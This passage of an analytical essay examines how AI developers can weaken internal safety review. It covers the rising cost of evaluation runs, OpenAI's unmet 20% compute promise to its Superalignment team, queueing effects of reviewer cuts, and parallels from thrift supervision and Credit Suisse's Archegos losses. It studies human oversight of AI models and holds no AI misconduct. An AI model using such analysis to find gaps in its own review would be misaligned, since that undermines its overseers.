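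The falling price helps reviewers little because it applies to abilities that earlier models already had. The model awaiting release is usually the newest and most expensive. A cheaper model can help grade the test results, but reviewers can't test it in place of the new model.

A budget that stays flat in dollars therefore buys fewer runs each year. Suppose $300,000 pays for 3,000 runs today. If the cost per run triples every year, the same money pays for 1,000 runs next year and 333 the year after. With no failures, 3,000 runs can rule out a failure rate above 1 in 1,000, but 333 runs can only rule out a rate above 1 in 111. If the cost per run rises by a factor of 18 every year, the budget pays for 167 runs next year and nine the year after, and nine runs without a failure are compatible with a model that fails 28% of the time.

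The range from 3 to 18 is only a rough guide, because it rests on five to seven record-setting models per benchmark and none of the three benchmarks is a safety test. The prices are also what customers pay, while a developer testing its own model pays its own costs. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) criticises a 2025 estimate by Gundlach and colleagues of falling inference costs (what it costs to run a trained model) for using two benchmarks and a few open models over a short period. That criticism concerns the falling trend, but the rising one rests on even fewer models. When Gundlach and colleagues looked at all models instead of just the best, they found that the cost of running a benchmark had stayed flat or increased. They left out newer benchmarks for agents, which they say are becoming prohibitively expensive. Those benchmarks are probably closer to what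 safety reviewers run.

The researchers also found that part of the recent progress came from spending more per question. Among the models with the best performance for their price, GPQA-Diamond scores improved about half as fast once they held the cost of the test constant. The effect was much smaller in mathematics and software engineering. Where the effect is large, a reviewer with a fixed budget per question will miss part of what a new model can do for a customer who spends more.

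### OpenAI's promise of 20%

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team to work out, within four years, how to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) named Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, as the team's leaders. They planned to build an AI system roughly as good as a human at alignment research and then use "vast amounts of compute" to scale up its work. OpenAI promised the effort 20% of "the compute we've secured to date" over the next four years. Leike wrote at the time that this was "not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

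The Superalignment team did research and had no right to stop a launch. Its experience is evidence about whether executives keep a promise of compute for safety, but it does not show a veto being made ineffective.

Leike resigned in May 2024, the same week that Sutskever's departure became public, and OpenAI dissolved the team. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reports Leike's public statement that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leadership about its core priorities for quite some time. He added that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" in its last months and that its research had become harder and harder to get done, but he gave no figures.

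A few days later, Fortune published *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), based on accounts from about six anonymous people familiar with the team's work. It reported that the team had never received anything close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. The team got a much smaller amount through the company's ordinary compute budget, which managers reassessed every quarter. Researchers could request additional "flex" compute between reassessments, but the sources said that leadership routinely turned the team down.

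According to the same sources, Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those who made the decisions. Neither replied to Fortune, and OpenAI didn't comment. Five sources said that access got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever and other board members tried and failed to remove Sam Altman as chief executive. That timing suggests that the team lost its chips when its leader lost his influence. Another source said that the problems had been there from the start, which suggests that the company had never arranged to provide the chips.

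The team still published research in December 2023 on using a weaker AI model to control a stronger one. One source said the shortage had prevented more ambitious work.

The promise was also unclear. One source told Kahn that nobody had explained how to calculate the 20%. It might mean 20% in each of four years, or 5% a year. It might also mean 1% or 2% a year at first, with most of the compute arriving in the fourth year.

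In a July 2024 letter published by Senator Schatz's office (2024), five US senators asked OpenAI whether it would honour the commitment and what steps it was taking. If it would not, they asked what share of its compute was going to safety research. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, replied that OpenAI would continue to uphold its promise of 20% of its compute for safety-related research over multiple years, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024). Altman wrote in a post carried by NDTV that the commitment covered "safety efforts across the entire company".

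The original announcement gives this reading some support. It dedicated the compute to solving superintelligence alignment and said that many teams would contribute, so it didn't clearly promise all the compute to one team. But it also described this work as an addition to existing efforts to make current products such as ChatGPT safer, whereas Altman's wording could include those efforts. Altman also left out the words "secured to date". Taken literally, this would make the promise much larger, though the omission may just have been carelessness in a short social media post.

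Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz returned to the subject in The New Yorker in April 2026. In the passages Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI #16*, four people who worked on the team or closely with it said it actually got between 1% and 2% of the company's compute. One researcher on the team said that most of this was on the oldest cluster, with the worst chips. Farrow and Marantz name none of the five. Tech Brew reported the team's share as 1% to 2% "on the oldest hardware", but the researcher said only that most of it was.

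Farrow and Marantz also report that the researchers believed OpenAI was keeping better hardware for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes. When Leike complained to Murati, she reportedly told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. Leike, who spoke to the magazine by name, called the arrangement "a pretty effective retention tool". IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy* notes that Altman disputes or doesn't recall several other events in the magazine's article.

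The claim that the team received far less compute than people expected is fairly well supported. Two publications reported it two years apart, and Leike's public statement is consistent with it, although the publications' anonymous sources may overlap. The evidence for the exact share and the state of the hardware comes only from anonymous accounts.

It is harder to show that OpenAI broke the literal promise. The New Yorker's 1% to 2% is a share of the company's compute, while OpenAI promised a share of what it had secured by July 2023. If the company's compute had doubled by the time the sources had in mind, their figure would equal 2% to 4% of the July 2023 amount. That is far below 20%, but not so far below the 5% a year needed to spread the promised compute evenly over four years. Murati's reported answer that the promise was unrealistic is more damaging than these figures, because a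 company saving most of the compute for later would have had no reason to say that.

### How a compute promise can shrink

The words "secured to date" fixed the promised amount while the company was growing very quickly. Investor.bg's *Приходите на OpenAI са надхвърлили 20 млрд. долара през 2025 г*, citing OpenAI's finance chief, reports that the company's computing capacity grew from 0.6 gigawatts in 2024 to 1.9 in 2025. Gigawatts measure electrical power, and newer chips do more with each watt, so the amount of computation probably grew even faster.

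Suppose a company has 100 units of compute in the first year of such a promise, and its compute triples every year. The table shows the share of total compute that safety work receives under the three readings Kahn's source described, assuming 1 unit a year for the slow start.

| Compute for safety | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | All four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 units every year | 20% | 6.7% | 2.2% | 0.7% | 2% |
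| 5 units every year | 5% | 1.7% | 0.6% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| 1 unit a year, then 17 | 1% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.5% |

Even on the most generous reading, a company that kept its word would give safety work 2% of its compute over the four years. Threefold growth is only an illustration, and OpenAI may grow more slowly. Mint's *Why was Claude Mythos really delayed?* describes a memo in which OpenAI told investors it expected capacity in the low double digits of gigawatts in 2027, which is a bit more than a doubling each year from 2025. At that rate, the fixed amount would still shrink as a share of OpenAI's compute, but more slowly.

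A promise of compute can also lose value if the compute arrives late. A company that leaves most of it until the fourth year can say for the first three years that it is keeping its word. By the fourth year, the researchers may have left, or the models they wanted to study may be out of date. OpenAI dissolved the team after less than a year.

Broadening what counts as safety has a similar effect. Suppose a company promises 20% of its compute to safety in general, then monitors every run of its models, which adds 20% to the compute those runs use. Monitoring would take a sixth of the new total, or about 17%, and would nearly fulfil the promise by itself. The monitoring could be very useful, but it could leave researchers and reviewers with hardly any more chips than before.

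Chip quality matters too. If an old chip does a third of the work of a new one, a team with 3% of the chips, all of them old, has about 1% of the computing power. Old chips may also have too little memory to run the newest model at a reasonable speed, which is a more serious problem for reviewers than for researchers who can experiment on smaller models.

Finally, a team can have a large compute allocation and still need permission to use it. Quarterly budgets and requests for flex compute are normal company practice, but they work badly for a reviewer who has just seen one failure in 300 runs and needs several thousand more runs before a launch next week.

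### Scarcity, and what a percentage can measure

The executives who refused the Superalignment team's requests for compute could defend themselves by pointing out that chips are scarce for every team. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said at a 2026 conference that the world would not have enough compute to meet all the demand, according to Big Technology's *Greg Brockman On OpenAI’s Plan To Win*. The OpenAI memo that Mint describes calls compute "a product constraint". Leaders who are short of compute must turn down many reasonable requests, so a refusal doesn't show that they are hostile to safety.

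This is a fair objection to some uses of the Superalignment story. Kahn gives no refusal rate for other teams, so his account can't show that leadership treated the Superalignment team worse than the rest. Evidence that OpenAI had reserved its better hardware for profitable work would come closer to showing this, but OpenAI denies doing so.

Scarcity is a weaker defence against the charge of breaking a promise, because nobody would need to promise a team its share if there were enough chips for everyone. The promise was useful to the researchers because it seemed to settle in advance who would go short, and by Leike's account it helped keep people at the company.

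Scarcity is also a weak reason for denying reviewers the compute to test a particular model, because many of the tests are small by the company's standards. Three thousand runs of eight hours, at one chip per run, would occupy 1,000 chips for a day. If each chip needs about 1.5 kilowatts including cooling, OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts in 2025 could power about 1.3 million chips. The test would take less than a thousandth of one day's capacity, and a hundred such tests would take about 8%. This estimate is crude, since large models run on many chips at once, with each group of chips handling many runs. Extensive elicitation would also take more compute. Still, an executive who refuses a test of this size is probably doing so because of other priorities or the launch date.

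The other half of the objection, which seems right, is that a percentage is a poor measure of whether review is adequate. A reviewer could have 20% of a company's chips and spend them on tests that miss the main danger, or have 0.1% and learn everything needed to make a decision. It makes more sense to start with the failure rate that the company must rule out, and work from there to the number of runs, chips and days. An executive can still offer a tenth of the runs, but the reviewer can then specify that the tests will rule out a failure rate of 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 1,000.

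Research has no such target, because nobody knows how much compute it would take to learn to control a system more intelligent than people. A percentage is crude but easy to state, and the allocation grows with the company if it is a share of current compute, not of the amount on the day of the announcement. If total compute and the compute needed for each experiment both triple, a constant share is still enough for the same number of experiments, while a fixed amount is enough for only a third as many.

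## Headcount: who is left to do the review

Even if a company runs a test 3,000 times, people still have to choose the tests, read the results that matter and judge whether they justify stopping a launch. A company can weaken this work without dismissing anyone. If it freezes hiring or leaves vacancies unfilled, the review team shrinks whenever someone quits. Managers can also lend reviewers to other projects for a few months, which leaves fewer people to do reviews but doesn't change the team's official size.

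A company can weaken safety review while barely changing the number of staff. When junior people replace senior ones, fewer reviewers can recognize a worrying result or hold out against an executive who wants to launch. A company that dissolves a team and moves its members elsewhere may keep every employee, but nobody is then responsible for the team's work as a whole. The company can also leave the team unchanged and launch more models, so the reviewers have less time for each one.

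### Small cuts and long queues

Suppose a safety team can complete ten reviews a month and developers send it eight. Some months bring more than eight, and some reviews take longer than others, so requests sometimes have to wait. If the team takes requests in order, and both their arrival and the length of each review are random, the average time from request to finished review is

1 / (capacity − load).

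Here that is 1/(10 − 8), or half a month. If the team loses a tenth of its capacity, it rises to 1/(9 − 8), or one month.

| Reviews the team can do per month | Average time to finish | Average number of unfinished reviews | Reviews that take more than a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 months | 4 | 14% |
| 9 | 1 month | 8 | 37% |
| 8.5 | 2 months | 16 | 61% |
| 8 | grows without limit | grows without limit | nearly all, eventually |

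Cutting the review team lengthens the wait for a review much more than the review itself. At full strength, a request waits 12 days on average and the review takes three. After the cut, the review takes a few hours longer, but the wait grows to almost 27 days. The original team was idle about a fifth of the time, and this spare capacity let it catch up after busy weeks. Unfortunately, a manager looking for savings will also notice the idle time.

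If hiring is frozen, a team of ten that loses one person a year would reach the second row after one year and the last row after two. Extra launches have the same effect as lost staff. If the team can still review ten models a month but developers send nine, the average time also doubles to a month.

Real teams differ from this model because long queues take time to build up and a sensible team reviews the most dangerous AI models first. If every review took exactly the same time, the average would still nearly double, from 0.3 months to 0.56. Reviewers can also prevent the delay by making each review a tenth shorter. A staffing cut may therefore weaken the tests, and an outsider who checked only whether reviews finished on time would miss it.

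The consequences also depend on whether launches go ahead by default when a review is unfinished. Suppose every launch is due a month after the request. If launches go ahead on the due date regardless, the cut raises the share without a finished review from 14% to 37%. If they have to wait, the cut raises the average delay past the due date from about two days to 11, and executives have a reason to hire more reviewers.

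### A supervisor's office that lost its staff

The clearest evidence on what happens when reviewers leave comes from the supervision of American savings and loan associations, or thrifts, which take deposits and traditionally lend the money to home buyers. In the early 1980s, regional Federal Home Loan Banks supervised them. In September 1983, the bank responsible for Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi, New Mexico and Texas moved from Little Rock to Dallas at a few months' notice. It offered employees little help with the move, and 37 of the 48 people in its supervision division resigned.

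Most of the remaining 11 were clerical staff or junior assistants. Two field agents had to cover almost 500 thrifts between them, whereas in later years a supervisor normally had no more than three. The agents still had the same powers to visit a thrift, judge the quality of its loans and press its board to correct problems.

Kandrac and Schlusche (2018), in *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking*, treated the move as a natural experiment, an accident that sorts similar firms into groups much as a researcher would. They compared thrifts in the district with thrifts in other districts, focusing on those with federal charters. These all faced the same rules on capital and permitted loans, so regulation could not explain a difference between the groups.

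The affected thrifts increased their risky property investments by about 7 percentage points as a share of assets. Kandrac and Schlusche calculate that even modest losses on these extra investments would have brought many of the thrifts close to insolvency. The thrifts also grew faster, used accounting tricks to make their capital look larger, and later failed more often. The published version of the paper, *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (2021), attributes the higher cost of these failures partly to longer delays in closing insolvent thrifts. Much of that cost fell on the government's deposit insurance fund, so the thrifts' owners had something to gain from weak review. An AI company that bears only part of the damage from a defective model has a similar incentive.

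Manela (2018), discussing the paper, lists two problems for studies of supervision. Supervisors may pay more attention to banks that are already risky, and a bad economy may both increase risk and reduce supervision. The first is a small problem here because the official reason for the move, Dallas's better transport links, had nothing to do with the condition of the thrifts. To address the second, Kandrac and Schlusche looked at similar commercial banks, which had a different supervisor but lent in the same local economy, and found no such pattern.

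The regional bank was slow to hire and train replacements, and a federal order to reduce staff at the end of 1983 reportedly made this harder. Bank Director reports that in 1986 the national board sent in 250 supervisors and examiners from other parts of the country for six weeks. According to the first version of the study (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2017), the affected thrifts stopped taking on additional risk after the outside staff arrived. An unrelated cause is unlikely to have started and stopped at the same times.

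This was a single event in one district, and supervision nearly stopped, so it is weak evidence about what happens when a team of ten loses one member. Examinations of the thrifts' accounts also fell sharply after the move, so the study can't fully separate the effect of losing supervisors from that of losing examiners. Recent deregulation had allowed thrifts to make new, risky investments, which probably made the effect larger. AI developers may be in a similar position because they keep finding new abilities in their models. But unlike the thrift supervisors, who were government agents outside the firms, safety reviewers mostly work for the company they review.

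Nobody seems to have moved the office to weaken supervision. Before the move, the regional bank's president had warned officials in Washington that he needed to keep his supervisors because their skills were hard to find in any job market.

### Experience and numbers at Credit Suisse

Credit Suisse's reviewers worked inside the company. The bank lost about $5.5 billion in March 2021 when Archegos, a firm that invested the fortune of former hedge fund manager Bill Hwang, could not pay what it owed. A committee of the bank's directors hired a law firm to investigate. The lawyers interviewed more than 80 current and former employees for Credit Suisse's *Report on Archegos Capital Management* (2021).

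Two groups were supposed to control the risk from Archegos. A small risk team inside Prime Services, the business that lent to hedge funds and similar clients, decided how much margin those clients had to post. Margin is the deposit that protects the bank if a client's investments lose value. A credit risk department independent of Prime Services set limits on how much the bank could lose.

Between 2015 and 2020, Prime Services cut its staff in the Americas by 44% while its managers tried to increase revenue. Its American risk team shrank only from nine people in January 2017 to eight in January 2021, but it became less experienced, a process one witness called "juniorization". One of its two managing directors had gone, two of the eight were now junior associates, and most of those with senior titles had less risk experience than their predecessors.

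In February 2020 the head of the team died in an accident. His replacement came from sales and marketing, where he had looked after Archegos for several years. He had never held a risk job and had to learn the work largely from his juniors. Under him, the team accepted $500 million in extra margin from Archegos when the credit risk department was urging $1 billion. The analyst who covered Archegos was responsible for about 100 clients.

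The independent risk function lost people too. Of its 94 managing directors in 2019, 37 had left by the end of March 2021, most of them involuntarily. The bank filled about 80% of the vacancies at that rank by promoting its own staff. Senior members of the credit risk department said its American hedge fund group was often behind on its work. In October 2020, the bank's internal auditors counted 180 breaches of credit limits caused by clients' new trades or collateral, which had been open for 47 days on average, and 824 caused by market movements, which had been open for 100 days on average. The auditors blamed the lack of deadlines, among other things, and the inquiry added that understaffing appeared to be a significant factor.

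The inquiry's other findings weaken this evidence that understaffing caused the loss. The inquiry found that the risks from Archegos "were identified and were conspicuous". The credit risk analyst responsible for Archegos raised concerns, as did his supervisor. A committee of senior managers discussed the client in September 2020 and again in March 2021, without setting a firm deadline for fixing the problem. The credit risk department itself agreed to raise Archegos's limits after the client had repeatedly broken them. If there had been more analysts, the same managers would probably have ignored their warnings too.

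More experienced staff might have helped. The inquiry argues that the people left in both groups lacked the "know-how or gravitas" to withstand pressure from the business and its clients. This is plausible, but some of the evidence comes from employees with an obvious reason to blame a shortage of colleagues. There is also no comparison group, such as a similar bank that kept its senior risk staff and dealt with the same client. The case does show how little a headcount can reveal, since the in-business risk team shrank by only one person in four years.

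### Departures at OpenAI

In August 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had left OpenAI that April, estimated that the company still had about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most economically valuable work. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) names several of those who left, including John Schulman, a co-founder. The leaders of the Superalignment team had already left in May.

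Kokotajlo described the departures as uncoordinated, with people "individually giving up" as the company turned towards products. If he is right, making the work less attractive shrank the group without OpenAI having to cut it. He had left four months earlier and decided for himself which colleagues to count. His figures also don't show how many people OpenAI hired for related work. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company was proud of its safety record but, according to Goldman, did not address the numbers. Some members of the Superalignment team, which had also struggled to get the compute it was promised, moved to other teams where they could work on similar projects.

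Another senior researcher, Miles Brundage, left OpenAI in October 2024. Fortune (2024) reported that the company's new chief economist would take over part of his group's work, but that Brundage did not say how OpenAI was redeploying the other staff.

In February 2026, Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that the company had broken up the seven-person team and moved its members to other teams. The team's purpose was to promote OpenAI's stated mission of ensuring that AGI benefits everyone, and Sam Altman had announced in September 2024 that Joshua Achiam would lead it. Achiam became "chief futurist". Panda (2026), in *OpenAI restructures mission alignment team, appoints Joshua Achiam as ‘Chief Futurist’*, called the change a restructuring and reported Achiam's statement that his new role would serve the same mission. So one person kept a version of the team's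 purpose, and he had left the company by August.

Like the Superalignment team, the Mission Alignment team appears to have had no power over launches, so ending the two teams did not remove a veto or the staff who served one. Losing the Superalignment researchers may have weakened review indirectly, since they might have developed better tests or become reviewers themselves. The effect of ending the Mission Alignment team is less clear, though launch reviewers may have lost some colleagues willing to argue with executives.

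The staff changes of summer 2026 involved people who worked more closely on safety review. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, left in July. His work had included the company's preparedness evaluations, which test for dangerous capabilities, according to The Next Web. Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams, left the same month. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, among the departures reported in August. One of Axios' sources described the wider executive departures as an overdue removal of underperforming leaders.

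Sources also disagree about whether OpenAI still has a separate Preparedness team. The Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded it in July, and the OECD's summary also describes it as dissolved. But OpenAI says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Even if the newspaper is right, the effect on review would depend on whether the same people still run the evaluations and have as much time for them.

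OpenAI's explanation for its July reorganisation shows that demand for review was growing. In a memo quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026), Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that the company was training models much faster and releasing them at much shorter intervals. The company may have expanded its review team to match, but Chen gave no figures for the number of reviewers.

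OpenAI could still stop a model after the departures. Two months after Saachi Jain replaced Heidecke as interim head of safety systems, the company dropped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. As with the earlier departures, only figures on finished and unfinished reviews would show whether the company's ability to examine its models got better or worse.

### Spreading reviewers out

Chen argued for the July reorganisation on the grounds that safety work should be part of model development and influence decisions about models and launches earlier. The argument is good but limited. Reviewers who sit with developers can see a problem before anyone has promised the model to a customer, and they hear things that never reach a formal report.

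Evidence from bank supervision offers some support for keeping reviewers close to what they review. *Hub-and-Spoke Regulation and Bank Leverage* finds that after a US regulator closed some of its field offices, the banks those offices had supervised borrowed more, paid out more cash and lent more than similar banks at the same time and place. The paper's preferred explanation is that local supervisors pick up information that a bank's reported figures don't fully capture. It also warns that local supervisors can end up serving the banks they watch.

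Credit Suisse had both an in-business risk team and an independent credit risk department. The in-business team talked to Archegos regularly and could see its individual positions, but it was also the more accommodating of the two. The independent department saw only totals in its main system and had to ask the business to run special tests.

Splitting reviewers into separate teams also makes queues longer. A single team that can do ten reviews a month and receives eight takes half a month on average to complete each one, including the wait. If it is split into two teams that can each do five and receive four, the average rises to a month. With four teams, it rises to two months. One team may be idle while another has a backlog, and a reviewer who knows one product can't easily help with a different one.

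Reviewers who know a product well could work faster, which could make up for this. If each of the two smaller teams became 20% faster, it could do six reviews a month, and each review would again take half a month on average. Each of the four teams would have to become 60% faster, which seems a lot to expect. A company could avoid much of the problem by placing some safety staff in product teams to spot trouble early and keeping a central group for the review itself. A board could also check more easily whether the central group was shrinking. When reviewers are spread across ten product teams, a manager can move one of them onto product work without anyone outside the team noticing.

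### Letting machines do the reviewing

Automation could speed up reviews much more than a few extra hires would. Suppose reviewers spend 60% of their time setting up tests and scoring the answers, and AI systems take over all of that work. The same people could then do 25 reviews a month instead of ten. At eight requests a month, the average review would take less than two days. Even if the company then cut the team by half, the average would be about a week, down from the original half a month.

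The saving can disappear quickly if automation also speeds up development. If the company halves the team and launches then double to 16 a month, the remaining staff can do only 12.5 reviews a month and the backlog keeps growing. The 40% of the work that people still do is the hardest part, because they have to decide what an odd result means and whether it should delay a launch. Losing senior reviewers is therefore more damaging, since the automated tasks are the ones a junior colleague could have done.

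Automated tests also create work when people don't trust them. In January 2020, Credit Suisse introduced a new model for estimating how much it could lose if a client failed to pay. The results were so volatile that when the model showed a breach, staff usually checked first whether the number was right. The bank had more warnings than before but too few people to find out which were real. The checks were slow, and in time staff largely disregarded the measure.

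Executives also control the budget for automation. Credit Suisse's in-business risk team had found a way to recalculate margin automatically on the kind of contract Archegos favoured, so that the deposit would keep up as the position grew. The change would have cost the bank about $150,000, and the business did not fund it. Even with funding, Archegos would have had to agree to the change.

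## Reporting lines: when reviewers depend on the people they review

The Credit Suisse risk team whose automation went unfunded belonged to the business whose risks it was supposed to control. Many reviewers are in a similar position, because the person who sets their budget, and often their pay, also wants the project under review to go ahead.

A direct reporting line runs from an employee to the boss who judges their work, sets their pay and can promote or dismiss them. A secondary line, often called a dotted line because organisation charts draw it that way, runs to someone who receives the employee's findings and may give professional guidance but has no power over pay or dismissal. For example, a safety reviewer in a product division might have a dotted line to the company's chief safety officer but report directly to the head of the division, who decides the reviewer's bonus.

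### How a boss can influence a finding

A boss who wants a launch can influence the reviewer without asking for a favourable finding. If the reviewer's bonus depends on the division's results, the reviewer has a stake in the launch. A reviewer who needs the boss's support for a promotion has a reason to avoid a quarrel. The boss can also decide how many people the reviewer may hire, which meetings the reviewer attends and how early the reviewer sees a model.

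These pressures matter because most findings involve judgement. Suppose a model completes three of ten hacking tasks, two of them only after a hint. The reviewer could accurately write either that the model shows limited skill or that it can hack with light assistance. A reviewer who picks the milder description isn't lying, and there will be no written instruction to pick it. They may not notice that these pressures made the milder wording seem fairer.

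The earlier example, in which releasing a defective model cost 100 units and stopping a sound one cost 20, can include this kind of pressure. Suppose that stopping any launch also costs the reviewer something personally, such as part of a bonus, and that the reviewer counts this as a further loss of k units. If p is the chance of a defect, stopping is then better only when

100p > 20(1 − p) + k, or p > (20 + k)/120.

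An alarm meant a 67% chance of a defect with the good test and a 40% chance with the moderately weakened one.

| Personal cost of stopping a launch | Chance of a defect needed to stop it | After an alarm from the good test | After an alarm from the weakened test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17% | Stops | Stops |
| 10 | 25% | Stops | Stops |
| 30 | 42% | Stops | Approves |
| 65 | 71% | Approves | Approves |

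The reviewer ignores an alarm from the good test only if the personal penalty for acting on it exceeds 60, but with the weakened test a penalty of just over 28 is enough. A dependent reviewer therefore needs stronger evidence than an independent one before acting, and a cut in testing can lead a dependent reviewer to ignore an alarm that an independent one would still act on.

A company could try to balance this by also penalising reviewers who approve defective models. In the example, this penalty would have to be six times as large as the one for stopping a launch, because at the threshold only one model in six is defective. Reviewers would also have to believe the penalty would be applied. A boss notices a cancelled launch immediately, but a defect may take years to cause harm, and by then the reviewer may have changed jobs.

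Dependence can also change who reviews. If a boss promotes the reviewers who are easy to work with and the others leave, the team will eventually consist of people who sincerely agree with the boss and would not report feeling any pressure.

The effect of this dependence varies with what the boss wants. Some executives value a reviewer's frankness enough to protect it, which is how the lent authority that Baker and colleagues describe survives. A chief executive who fears an accident more than a delay may even push a reviewer to be stricter. But a reviewer who is free to object only under such a boss will lose that freedom when the boss changes.

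### Low priority in technology companies

Most research on reviewers inside technology companies concerns responsible AI, a broad term for work on the fairness, privacy, transparency and safety of AI products. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of how people in industry do this work.

The researchers began with 45 papers they already knew, searched databases by keyword, and then followed citations in both directions until they found nothing new. They included only peer-reviewed research with participants working in industry, published up to August 2025. The earliest paper was from 2019. They read all the papers without generative AI and sorted the findings into themes. Interviews were by far the most common method, used in 106 studies, with 27 participants on average. Only two studies used controlled experiments.

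More than 120 of the 161 papers mention that companies often give responsible-AI work lower priority than other AI development. Many participants said that model developers or product teams set their schedules and budgets. Some knew how to check for bias thoroughly but had time only for a superficial check. Leaders often resisted arguments for responsible-AI work that would cost money or delay a launch.

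Participants said their teams were severely understaffed, and companies tended to assign software engineers and data scientists to the main product first. Design and policy jobs were scarce and often insecure. Some employees moved to better-resourced work, while others stayed but worried that their reviews were turning into box-ticking. Startups generally had even less capacity for such work than large companies.

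The 120 papers are about three-quarters of the total, but they may not represent three-quarters of companies, since several studies may have covered the same large employers. Most of the evidence also comes from people describing their own working conditions, and people in most jobs tend to say they need more time and money. More than 120 papers also report that people doing this work lack expertise or training, so some shallow reviews may have come from a lack of skill instead of pressure from above. Still, so many separate groups of interviewees are unlikely to have invented the same problem.

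Deng and colleagues also found improvement. In studies from before 2022, employees often tested for unfair results only after a public complaint, or because one person cared about it. Since 2023, researchers have described regular testing procedures, specialised jobs and mandatory checklists. In one study, 26 people interviewed in both 2020 and 2023 saw a general shift towards taking AI ethics seriously. At some companies, good documentation now counts towards an employee's performance targets. This is directly relevant to dependence because it gives staff a career reason to do the work properly.

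Reviewers seem to be gaining authority more slowly. Some researchers have proposed internal review boards for algorithms, modelled on the committees that approve medical research. Deng and colleagues report that such boards are still rare and often lack clear authority, resources or a proper place in development. They warn of "symbolic compliance", in which a company adopts committees and procedures that satisfy a regulator but change little about its products. A company can therefore have more reviewers with better job titles who still depend on product teams for their time.

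### When product managers control the time

Two interview studies describe this dependence in more detail. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 25 people, most of them current or former ethics staff at technology companies. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024) draws on interviews with 26 people who had worked on AI ethics at eight companies.

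In the first study, participants said product managers held the power, since they bring together the people and money for a product and decide whether there is time for anything else. An ethics team that wanted a new dataset, or staff to relabel an old one, sometimes had to ask the product team for the money. Leadership set the launch dates. Product teams often consulted the ethics staff only after training the model, when a serious objection would mean redoing months of work.

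Ethics staff therefore had to stay on good terms with the people whose work they criticised. A participant whom Ali and colleagues call Ayesha said that she needed engineers' help but couldn't ask for it too often. Kate, another participant, avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and told product teams that she was there to help them make a better product. This worked well for her, but the approach is less useful for problems unrelated to product quality. Ahlawat and colleagues found that companies rarely gave such problems priority unless they were likely to breach regulations.

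When reviewers depend on the people they review, that dependence can change a review without anyone giving an order. A reviewer who knows which objections will be heard raises those and drops the rest. A danger that would mainly harm people who don't use the product is probably harder to present as a product flaw.

Ethics staff also relied on the goodwill of product teams for access. According to Ahlawat and colleagues, the teams that let them work on their products were often those with a personal interest in the subject and some spare time. Reviewers who have to be invited will therefore tend to see the work of the most careful developers. In Ali and colleagues' study, a director at a large company said that he had never needed to consult its fairness team and that problems rarely surfaced because the company was well managed, though academics had repeatedly criticised his part of the company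 for racial bias in its algorithms.

Career concerns came up often in the study. Companies judged employees on product measures such as revenue or monthly users, so an engineer who delayed a launch to investigate an ethical problem could damage their prospects. Ethics staff felt at risk too. One of them, whom the study calls Dave, had started the AI ethics work at his employer but left because he expected to be the one who had to tell teams to cancel a launch. He said the company put this pressure on people who were "not senior enough to be making those decisions".

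Reorganisations could make matters worse without anyone intending it. An intern told Ali and colleagues that his team had three bosses in three months. Ethics staff who relied on personal relationships had to rebuild them each time, with no guarantee that a new manager would support them as the last one had. In the second study, several participants lost their jobs in layoffs before or after their interviews. At one company, a volunteer informally took over part of the work of a senior ethics employee who had been laid off.

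The same intern in Ali and colleagues' study worked for a company that made its money from keeping users engaged. His job was to find evidence that a change to slow users down would save more money than it cost. He never saw anyone produce evidence that strong, and the company's data systems were poorly suited to finding it. Without that evidence, the company left the product as it was.

Formal procedures helped somewhat. Ahlawat and colleagues found that companies with established release processes had several checkpoints, and specific people had to approve each stage. Product teams expected the review and thought about possible harms beforehand. Senior leaders read the documents closely enough to ask whether a team had picked only its best results. Reviewers could insist on essential changes before release, though they often left slower ones for a later version.

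But a formal process didn't guarantee influence. One participant, who worked at a company with well-defined guidelines and release procedures, was brought in three months before an important launch and told, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think. Do your best."

Several of Ahlawat and colleagues' participants didn't want the final say. They thought their job was to give product teams good information, and that product managers were better placed to weigh a harm against a benefit. This may be a sincere and sensible view of their role, or it may be what people come to believe after years of having no authority. It is hard to tell which from interviews.

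Both samples are small and probably unrepresentative. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get 25 interviews, and many of those who declined mentioned confidentiality agreements or legal advice. The interviews could understate the problem if the people most afraid of their employers stayed silent, or overstate it if people with a grievance were more eager to talk.

### From ethics staff to people with a veto

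Most of the people in these studies could only advise. An officer with a formal veto doesn't have to persuade a product manager to delay a launch, so the findings about persuasion only partly apply to that officer. Reviewers at companies with formal release procedures were also in a better position, which suggests that written rights do some good.

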